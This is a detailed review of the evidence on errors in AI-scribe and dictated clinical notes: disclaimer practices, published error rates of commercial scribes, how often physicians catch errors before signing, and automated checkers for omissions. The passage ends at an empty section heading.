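The case didn't test a disclaimer, though it is often cited in arguments about them. The summary was unsigned, and none of these accounts mentions a stamp. A stamp might have made the nurse hesitate, though the missing signature had not. It would not have appeared on the order form, because the nurse copied only the dose. Wynn reports that doctors began adding disclaimers to transcribed reports after the verdict, to limit their own responsibility. If so, the verdict was an odd reason to add them, since the jury had blamed the hospital and its contractors.

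### What payers, accreditors and insurers advise

When the Medicare contractor CGS reviews claims, it counts signatures such as "Signed but not read", "Signed before reading" and "Dictated by" as errors, but accepts "Reviewed by" and "Electronically verified by" (*Signatures*, 2013). Horty Springer quotes another contractor, WPS, which told doctors that disclaimers about transcription do not remove their responsibility for the record, and that they should verify the text before signing.

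Under these rules, doctors risk losing the fee if they admit to not having read a note. They will probably still be paid if they sign it unread in the usual way, because the contractor can't tell that they skipped the review.

The Joint Commission recommends checking dictated text instead of attaching a warning to it. In its advisory, it favors using a professional editor over relying on the doctor alone, and suggests having a specialist edit a random 1% of speech recognition documents, if possible before they reach the chart. These recommendations come from the documentation industry, which has an interest in employing such editors, but the random sample is sensible because it would give a hospital an error rate. The Joint Commission is less strict about timing, and its *History and Physical* confirms that none of its standards specifically requires a doctor to sign a dictated history and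 examination before the patient has a procedure.

Malpractice insurers mostly advise against disclaimers. COPIC argues that they offer no real protection and may increase liability, because the doctor has acknowledged possible errors without fixing them. It expects that "AI generated but not read" will not be accepted practice. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, cites a similar warning from the insurer SVMIC, whose director of risk education thinks a disclaimer could draw the attention of a lawyer deciding whether to sue. *Using AI medical scribes*, published by the insurer TMLT, cites guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards that discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated text. Some hospitals have acted on such advice. The health system Beaumont found the disclaimer in some of its doctors' notes and told them it gave no legal protection.

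*Why Disclaimers Don't Belong in Patient Charts* (2026), an article in an urgent care journal, overstates the agreement when it claims that CMS and malpractice experts "universally" consider "dictated but not read" unacceptable. CMPA advises doctors to keep unreviewed text out of the record, but says that any that has to go in should be marked as unread and reviewed at the first opportunity.

The legal advice is also less solid than it sounds. CMPA, COPIC and Horty Springer cite no ruling in which a court weighed a disclaimer. Horty Springer bases its claim that lawyers for injured patients love these disclaimers on an anonymous message-board post. CMPA is more careful. It says a court might expect error-free dictation or a prompt review if a doctor knew that colleagues would rely on an unread note. How long the note went unread, and why, would probably matter, and administrative convenience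 would rarely be a good enough reason. A court might also hold it against a doctor if they later disputed the note's accuracy.

### Whether the warning helps the next reader

The best argument for the stamp is that it's true and useful. A specialist's letter that arrives today, marked as unreviewed, may be better for the patient than a perfect one next week. The doctor who receives it knows to be careful, and the CMPA recommends calling the author if an error could have serious consequences. An unreviewed letter with an ordinary signature is worse because the reader has no reason to call.

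This argument works only if doctors put the disclaimer on the notes they haven't read and no others. If a template adds a speech recognition warning to every note, readers learn nothing from it about a particular note. Most clinicians will probably stop noticing the warning after seeing it a few hundred times.

The reader often can't act on the warning either. Context makes it clear that "cereal high resolution anoscopy", one of the slips Zhou and colleagues found in the software's output, should say "serial". Context is much less help with some of their other examples. The software turned a 17-year-old into a 70-year-old, Rapamune (a drug that prevents organ rejection) into verapamil (a heart drug), and a patient who disagreed with a recommendation into one who agreed. Each wrong version reads perfectly well, and the author, who is best placed to notice the error, hasn't checked the note.

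Readers who ignore the warning may take on some of the legal risk. CMPA notes that an injured patient might also sue a doctor who relied on a report knowing that its author had not reviewed it. The stamp is also written evidence that the author did not review the note, and it stays there if the author never returns to do so.

A disclosure that AI drafted the note can be more useful than these warnings, because readers then know what kind of mistake to look for. They have reason to doubt smooth sentences as well as garbled ones.

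For doctors who still want a disclaimer, COPIC suggests stating that voice recognition helped create the document, that the author reviewed it, and that readers should report any errors. This is better than a warning because the doctor affirms having reviewed the document. But a template can add this statement just as easily, and if the doctor then signs the note without reading it, the record contains a false statement, whereas "dictated but not read" would have been true.

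## Errors in the drafts of commercial AI scribes

When a doctor uses an AI scribe instead of dictating a note, the software chooses the words, so the work left for the doctor's review depends on how often the software makes errors. Fox and colleagues have published the most detailed count so far. They ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026, and after a deliberately harsh review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Under a more lenient rule, they got 96.5% on a sample of the same notes. Other teams' published figures differ almost as widely, so it matters how each team counted.

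### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes, which they identify only as Scribes A, B and C, on 142 consultations. In 57 of these, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received the audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes for each consultation, one short and one detailed. The three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

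An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then read every note twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every one of these 5,898. Both had the full note and transcript, and instructions to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so. If they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 verified findings, about one in ten of the errors reviewed.

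Claude Opus 5 rejected 90.6% of its own suggestions on review, more than the 81.3% that GPT-5.5 rejected.

Several passes often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The headline rate avoids this problem because it counts notes, and 177 of the 565 had at least one verified finding. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but this isn't a fair ranking because Scribe A did not have to transcribe speech. The planted details don't explain the headline rate, since notes from the consultations that contained them had a rate of 18.3%, compared with 43.4% for the British consultations with actors.

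None of the products had access to a patient record, although scribes built into a hospital's system often do. Without one, the software couldn't look up a patient's name or sex, and it sometimes made them up. Excluding these invented identities lowers the rate to 27.3%, and also excluding the calendar dates that the software made out of words like "yesterday" lowers it to 24.8%. The lower figure doesn't predict how a scribe with access to the record would perform, because a record might prevent other errors too, and the researchers didn't test what happens when the record and the conversation disagree.

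Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which suspected errors the models had upheld. One, a physician and an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. The samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians thought all 13 were real. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. The checks don't show whether nearly everything in the samples was a genuine error, in which case 31.3% is probably too low, or whether clinicians tend to agree when someone hands them a suspected error.

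The census has other limits. It included no real patients, and real consultations are longer and messier. It covers only general practice and outpatient visits in English. The researchers had no human-written notes of the same consultations, so they can't say whether the scribes did worse than a doctor would have. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They used none of Composo's products in the study, and they published the findings, instructions and code so that others can repeat it. But they withheld the product names and the notes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

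### The main kinds of error

The findings include omissions, inventions and distortions, often within the same group.

| Kind of error | Verified findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps; the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible; the note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
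| History written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | On a telephone call, the clinician mentions being unable to examine the patient; the note has an examination section that describes the rash |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that reception still has to book appears as performed in clinic that day |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The thumb splint that the clinician rejected in favour of a wrist brace appears as applied |

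Errors in allergies and medications are probably the most worrying, because they are common and other clinicians act on those parts of a note. A doctor can at least compare the medication list with the prescriptions in the patient's chart.

Invented names should be rarer where the scribe has the patient's record, but they point to a wider problem. In these cases, the software filled gaps in the audio with specific details, whereas the transcriptionists in the study by Zhou and colleagues left question marks. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes flagged a gap properly, so they can't give a rate for this.

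Doctors should easily spot an invented examination section in the note of a telephone call. After an in-person visit, a doctor who examined the patient's chest may be less likely to notice an extra line about the abdomen. The next reader cannot tell that the scribe made it up, and will take it as something the doctor observed.

A plan recorded as done can delay care, since nobody books a test that seems to have happened already. In a related group of 14 findings, the note recorded options as orders, such as a choice between two antibiotics that became two prescriptions. The researchers graded 44 of the 46 findings in the two groups as critical, meaning they could plausibly change what a clinician does or put a patient at risk. The models upheld only 4.5% of the suspected errors of this kind, the lowest share of any category, so the true number may be much higher.

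The example of the retracted splint comes from one consultation and amounts to about two distinct errors, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. It is hard to classify because the clinician mentioned the splint and the software recognized the word correctly.

One large group of findings, 53 in 22 consultations, came from Scribe A leaving out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. This happened in both of the product's note formats, so the vendor could perhaps fix it by changing them. Most of the other problems are not specific to one vendor. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into eleven broad types, and for nine of these, at least two products made the same type of error in the same consultation. They cite an evaluation of four products at an NHS trust in Oxford, in which accuracy depended more on the clinical setting than on the product.

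Such errors also occur with real patients. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found scribes making errors in drug names and diagnoses in the health service, where 27 products are in use.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much their strict instructions mattered by having Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes again, with only the instructions changed.

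Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject any suspected error that it could explain as paraphrase, normal documentation practice or justified inference, or dismiss as clinically unimportant. It also had to reject whenever it was unsure. Under the lenient instruction, it had to uphold a suspected error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

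| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction, strict or lenient, had by far the largest effect on the number of errors upheld. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made hardly any difference. The lenient review upheld everything the strict panel upheld, plus another 889 suspected errors.

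The strict figure is roughly the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the lenient figure is the share that a careful colleague would send back. Neither is the true error rate. The lenient standard is closer to the one a doctor is supposed to apply before signing, and the clinicians in the blinded checks seem to have applied a similar one. But it also counts many problems that are only matters of tidiness. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, compared with 88.5% under the lenient instruction. A hospital mainly worried about harm to patients would probably want a standard somewhere in between.

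The rule also affects which kinds of error are counted. The panel upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and other values, which can be checked against the transcript, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, where reviewers must judge whether the missing fact belonged in the note. In a check of 40 rejected omissions, ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, possibly where no reader would look for it. The low rate for omissions is largely why they make up just 23% of the verified findings. They would have been the largest group if the panel had upheld them as often as it upheld invented content.

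Scribe vendors have also found that the error rate they measure depends on how the notes are reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite one company's study in which the rate of flagged errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another company reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians judging the same notes unaided found errors in 6.2%.

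### Why published error rates disagree

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. A senior physician edited recordings of 11 real clinic visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident read the doctor's while the scribe was running. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then found 127 errors in the drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the 44 drafts (70%) had at least one.

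That is more than twice the rate in the census, but it doesn't mean the products were worse. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, so they could easily notice what was missing. They were also looking for errors, while the models in the census had instructions to dismiss them. A rate of 70% is well within the range that Fox and colleagues got from one set of notes by changing the reviewer and the instruction. The test was small, and probably easier for the software than a real visit, since people reading from an edited script rarely mumble or interrupt each other.

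The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix of errors differed. Irrelevant or misplaced text accounted for 25% of one product's errors and 6% of the other's.

Other teams have found even higher shares of omissions. In Kernberg and colleagues' *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), omissions were 86.3% of the errors. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of 14 simulated visits and a one-line prompt, then scored its notes against lists of key facts drawn up by two experts. Scoring against a list is a good way to find omissions, and ChatGPT-4 with a one-line prompt is not a commercial scribe. Taylor Anderson led a 2025 test of five commercial platforms, in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors. Federal Practitioner reports that the same test found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could have caused moderate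 to severe harm.

The gap shrinks when researchers count errors in the same units. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a University of California pilot where doctors assessed their own drafts.

Error rates can also look lower when they are counted per sentence instead of per note. O'Kane and colleagues cite invented content in 1.47% of note sentences, which seems very low beside one note in three. But if a note has 30 sentences and each independently has that chance of containing something invented, about 36% of notes will have at least one.

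Ontario officials tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations while choosing approved suppliers, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, nine of the 20 scribes invented information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that the inventions included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned.

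Of 20 products, 17 left key mental-health details out of their notes in at least one of two tests, and six did so in both. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that 30% of products had incomplete documentation or omissions. This figure probably counts only the six products that failed both tests, since counting all those that failed at least one would give 85%. The institute adds that the results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

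Hospitals that buy a scribe face the same difficulty. NHS England tells them to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no standard for calculating one. They cite a vendor that publishes a score of 90.2% for captured information but counts only major or critical gaps. A hospital could instead repeat the census on its own consultations. The AI review of all 565 notes cost about $530, but with real patients the hospital would have to send complete transcripts to two AI companies.

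### Eleven scribes against 18 clinicians

Reddy and colleagues compared AI scribes' notes with human-written ones for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. They published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026.

The researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits with actors as patients: back pain, chest pain, a new diagnosis of diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists the clinicians as physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. There were 30 raters, and according to NEJM Clinician, six of them scored each note without knowing its origin. The raters used a modified PDQI-9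 scale, which gives up to 50 points across ten qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was for back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 and the scribes' 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner.

Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were widest for the noisy and masked visits, so the back pain visit was probably one of these, and poor sound may explain much of its 23.5-point gap.

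The clinicians also had the advantage of not writing their notes in a working clinic. But they weren't professional scribes, who might have scored higher still. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a buyer can't tell whether the best of the eleven came close to the human notes.

A note can lose points for rambling, so its quality score doesn't measure its error rate. The scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the original PDQI-9 hardly correlated. Having six raters per note reduces this problem, and disagreement between them is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for back pain.

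The scribe vendor Suki found a much smaller gap between AI and physicians' notes, using a similar scale. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote notes from recordings of 97 real visits, and blinded reviewers compared them with notes by Suki's product. The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. Reviewers rated the AI notes as more thorough but less accurate, and preferred them slightly more often overall. They flagged invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

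Suki had an interest in the outcome, and its researchers excluded recordings with very poor sound, on which the scribes in the Veterans study seem to have done worst. A single physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so one unusually good or careless writer could have shifted the result. Still, the 20% shows that reviewers find unsupported statements in human notes when they look for them.

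### Errors in notes that clinicians write themselves

The clinicians in both comparisons worked from recordings, but doctors ordinarily write notes from memory, often using templates and sometimes hours after the visit. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 appointments with 11 clinicians at Veterans clinics that used no scribes, then compared the clinicians' notes with the recordings.

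Nearly half of the notes included information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The researchers suspect it came from templates, which can insert standard text about a physical examination that the clinician then has to correct. This resembles the invented examinations in the AI drafts, except that the clinician chose to insert the text. Some of the missing information may have been true, since a doctor can look at a patient's skin without commenting on it.

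The notes also left a lot out. Only 31% fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised. For psychological and social issues, the figure was 45% when the patient had brought them up and 92% when the clinician had. A doctor may have good reasons to leave something out, so these omissions aren't all errors. Reviewers of AI drafts also have to judge which omissions are errors. A scribe might leave out less if it picks up concerns that the clinician passed over.

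In an earlier study that Weiner and colleagues describe, actors visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the consultations. Across 105 visits, the physicians' notes omitted 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about 4.3 and 1.7 per visit. That is about twice as many errors per note as Biro and colleagues found in AI drafts. But the actors played set cases, so the researchers knew in advance what each note should contain, and checking against a more complete list finds more errors.

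Patients find errors too. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* cites an American survey of more than 22,000 people who had read their own notes. About one in five reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. The most common mistakes were in diagnoses, medical histories, medications and test results. This isn't a precise error rate either, because patients may dispute entries that the doctor would defend, and they can overlook technical errors.

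Human notes contain many errors too, but these studies don't show whether a doctor who starts using a scribe will have more or fewer errors to correct. Only Suki's study applied the same method to AI and human notes of the same real visits, and the physicians who wrote its human notes had never met the patients.

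## What physicians change and miss before signing an AI-drafted note

An error in a draft does little harm if the physician corrects it before signing, but hospitals rarely know how many errors remain in signed notes. They can ask physicians which errors they noticed and count the words physicians changed. UC Davis Health, a university health system in California, did both when it tried out an AI scribe in July and August 2024.

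Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 volunteer physicians to rate ten AI-drafted notes on each of two days. Most rated fewer. In total, they rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted for them (4.7%).

The physicians looked for four kinds of error and rated each one they found from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming nobody corrected it.

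| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's medication listed as the patient's | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician hadn't proposed, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Invented content was less common than omissions but more often serious, although the numbers are small.

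The physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts, which is probably too high. They were judging drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later and in a quarter of cases more than 21 hours later, and the survey didn't ask them to check a transcript. If the scribe left out something the physician had also forgotten, the omission doesn't appear in the table.

### Why an unedited note is hard to interpret

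The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians edited, dividing the number of words they added, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, Taylor and colleagues could get this figure for only 960 individual notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A physician may leave a note unedited after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or without reading it at all, and the edit percentage is zero in both cases. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have left far more than 14.9% of notes unedited without letting through any error they would have recognised. The 14.9% figure is therefore neither evidence of carelessness nor reassuring. To learn more, a hospital could compare a sample of its unedited notes with the recordings,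 or check how long each draft was open before the physician signed it.

Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, the most of any specialty with data, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. They were probably mostly rewriting drafts to suit their own style, though the editing data cover only 21 of their notes.

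Interviews at the same health system support this interpretation. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026), Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians, 18 of whom had used the scribe, Abridge. One physician normally copies the previous visit's note forward and updates it, and had to delete and redo what the scribe produced. Another writes a preliminary note before seeing the patient and puts a copy of the scribe's note underneath. Their editing percentages would reflect these habits as well as any errors in the scribe's notes.

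Many of the physicians described their approach as "trust but verify". Some worried that colleagues weren't verifying enough, and so trusted those colleagues' notes less. The interviews can't show whether the worry was justified. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who do not recognise their own notes. This could be because they signed without reading or because the wording wasn't theirs.

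Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes over time, with a rise as a sign of falling vigilance. This is easy and worth doing, but the share would also rise if the software improved. They hadn't yet compared the editing data with the physicians' ratings, so the pilot doesn't show whether physicians corrected the errors they reported.

### How many errors reviewers catch

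The census of three scribes by Fox and colleagues stopped at the drafts and did not measure sign-off, so it gives no catch rate.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *CARE*. They were developing software to flag errors in medical summaries and tested how well clinicians did without it. In 38 reviews, clinicians received an AI-written summary and its full source, either the transcript of a simulated clinic visit or a set of hospital notes. They highlighted anything important in the source that the summary lacked, then edited the summary. On average, they found 50.4% of the omissions. They removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained invented content.

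The study included only three clinicians, all of them co-authors. One found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%.

In most respects the conditions were easier than a real clinic. The clinicians had the source in front of them, knew they were looking for omissions and spent 11.4 minutes on each review. A doctor signing a note at the end of the day would probably catch fewer. But an AI model, GPT-5, had decided which omissions counted, and the clinicians often disagreed with it about what mattered. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were on the model's list. Some of the omissions they "missed" may have been details that they would have chosen to leave out. (In a separate check, the model's judgements matched those of two clinicians almost as well as the two clinicians matched each other, so the list wasn't arbitrary.)

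One vendor study appears to give a lower catch rate, with clinicians finding errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer finding them in 24.4%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as a five-country simulation by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the vendor.

Dividing one figure by the other would give the share of errors that clinicians catch, about a quarter, only if everything the automated reviewer flagged was a real error and it had missed nothing. In another study led by Bergman, ten outside clinicians agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict about whether an automated flag was genuine. Much of the gap between the two figures may therefore be disagreement about what counts as an error. The clinicians in the five-country study were also assessing notes for research, not signing them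 for a patient they had just seen.

The best figure from real signing still comes from dictated notes, where doctors' review removed about half of the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had left. The result from Bedi and colleagues is very close to this, but probably by coincidence, since the texts, errors and working conditions were all different.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* comes closer to sign-off in one respect, because it had two outside physicians rate notes that general practitioners had already edited and approved. The raters did not know which notes predated the AI scribe. They also had no access to the scribe software or the patients' records, so they could judge whether a note was clear and well organised but not whether it was true.

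Nobody appears to have published what share of errors doctors catch in the AI scribe notes they sign in their ordinary work. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in real patients' records, but they could compare recordings with drafts and signed notes afterwards, as the dictation study did. The August commentary *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) calls for studies that follow errors from the visit through the draft to the signed note and beyond.

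### An illustration with three catch rates

Physicians in the UC Davis pilot reported 142 errors in 356 drafts, or roughly 400 per 1,000 drafts, including about 65 per 1,000 that they rated 4 or 5. To illustrate why the missing number matters, the table applies three assumed catch rates to these figures. The rates are those of the weakest, average and strongest clinician in the test by Bedi and colleagues. The results are not estimates for UC Davis or anywhere else.

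| Assumed catch rate | Errors left in 1,000 signed notes | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 52 |
| 50% | 200 | 32 |
| 70% | 120 | 19 |

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign 1,000 notes in about ten weeks. At the middle rate, about three of those notes each week would contain a serious error, assuming no note has more than one.

The calculation treats all errors as equally easy to catch. In the dictation study, doctors removed a larger share of significant errors than of errors in general, so the last column may be too high. But the starting figure includes only errors that physicians noticed, so it may be too low. With the 2.9 errors per draft that Biro and colleagues counted in their small test of two scribes, a 50% catch rate would leave 1,450 errors in 1,000 notes. Most of those would be minor, but the number of errors in drafts is at least as uncertain as the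 share that reviewers catch.

### Time saved and time needed for review

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save doctors time, and careful review uses up some of that time. The largest study of the time saved, published in JAMA in 2026, covered 8,581 clinicians in five health systems. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the researchers used activity logs from the electronic record instead of asking doctors, and found an average saving of only 13 minutes of documentation time. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, instead describes the saving as 13 minutes a day of all time spent in the record, a 3% reduction.

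Spread over 20 visits, a saving of 13 minutes a day is only 39 seconds per visit. The logs presumably include the time doctors spent reading and correcting drafts in the record, so this is the saving after that review. If they had spent another 40 seconds reviewing each draft, they would have saved no time.

A full check against the source would take much longer. The unaided clinicians in the test by Bedi and colleagues needed about 8.4 seconds for each sentence of source text. At that pace, checking the average visit transcript in their collection, which has 52 sentences, would take about seven minutes, and checking 20 would take well over two hours. Hospitals are unlikely to schedule that much time. In practice, doctors probably read the draft, compare it with what they remember and look up anything that seems odd.

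In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes (2025)*, some physicians reported that drafts needed only minor editing, while others described extensive editing as a burden. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, thinks that reviewing notes has used up the time the scribe saved. The errors she describes take attention to find. When one of her patients said she could try eating more meat for protein, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. The software can also confuse "do" with "don't".

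Andrews also warns that if managers expect scribes to make doctors more efficient, doctors may get more work and have less time to review notes. Some of the UC Davis physicians shared this concern. Checking could then get worse even if the scribe saves time on every note.

### Whether software can find what the signer misses

The usual automated check is an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues found that such judges are good at spotting text that shouldn't be there but very poor at spotting what is missing.

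The researchers first needed notes with known errors. They couldn't treat clinicians' own notes as the correct version, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript. They repaired these notes, added others based on consultations they had written themselves, and made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The main test used 495 pairs. In 293 the flawed note lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered.

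The study tested eight versions of a judge, varying what it had to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and how many times it ran. The basic measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

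The task is harder in a hospital, where there is no correct version of the note to compare with. The best yes-or-no version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones. Rewording the instructions mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, without making them better at telling the two groups apart.

This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. The researchers got better results by having a model first work out what the note should contain. In one method, a model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, usually about 40. Another model removes weak items and grades the rest by importance, and the software then checks whether each fact is in the note. If a critical fact is missing, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the software flags the note and names the fact. The other method costs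 less to run. It puts the whole procedure into a single prompt and lets the model reason. The model then scores the note out of ten, and any score below ten counts as a flag.

The researchers then ran both methods and the best simple judge on 261 real scribe notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error.

| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no verified error flagged |
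|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact list, each fact checked | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact list in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Listing the facts helps, but on the planted errors even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. On real notes it caught far more but also raised many more false alarms. A doctor with 20 sound notes a day would get four or five false alarms from the method that checks each fact, and about nine from the single prompt. Most doctors would soon start dismissing them. Some of these alarms may be justified, since the census used a strict standard and could have missed real omissions. With a stricter cut-off chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of those with an omission and 5.2% of the others. That is more tolerable, but the doctor would still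 have to find most of the omissions.

Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note, such as a finding that is in the assessment but not in the examination section. Of 57 such notes, the method that checks each fact flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor reading the whole note might still find the fact, but one who reads only the examination section would not.

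Checking each fact costs about $0.45 per note, compared with less than five cents for the single prompt. It is also worse than a simple judge at detecting additions, so a hospital would have to run both. The researchers designed the method themselves, and they sell evaluation software.

Clinicians may not share the AI judges' weakness at finding omissions. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians dealt with omissions and invented sentences at similar rates, and in a test that planted errors in drafted messages, physicians missed both kinds about equally often. If so, an AI judge could reasonably take over some of the search for additions, leaving the doctor more time to think about what is missing.

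### What happened when clinicians saw the flags

To test whether doctors act on alerts, Bedi and colleagues had their three clinicians do another 37 reviews with flags from the software, CARE, visible. CARE marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that seem important but may be missing from the summary. Users choose how many errors to tolerate, and CARE sets its thresholds accordingly, using examples with known errors. At the setting the researchers used for their main results, it should on average miss at most 15% of a document's omissions.

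In one simulated visit about heart failure, CARE marked six of the 33 summary sentences and six of the 38 conversation turns. The marked passages included both unsupported sentences and both omissions. Longer documents need far more marking to meet the target. In the hospital records, CARE had to mark over 60% of the source sentences, so the doctor would still have to reread most of the record.

In the clinician test, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. But this counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance with so few reviews. According to a model's check of the edited summaries, clinicians reduced omissions by about the same amount with the flags as without them. The software showed clinicians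 more of the missing facts, but there is no good evidence that more of those facts reached the final text.

This was a small, early test, and the clinicians used an earlier version of the software. One of them rewrote most summaries from scratch and so used the flags less. Still, a hospital that buys a checker should measure the signed notes, because the number of errors the checker finds doesn't show how many the doctors fix.

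### How a signed error spreads

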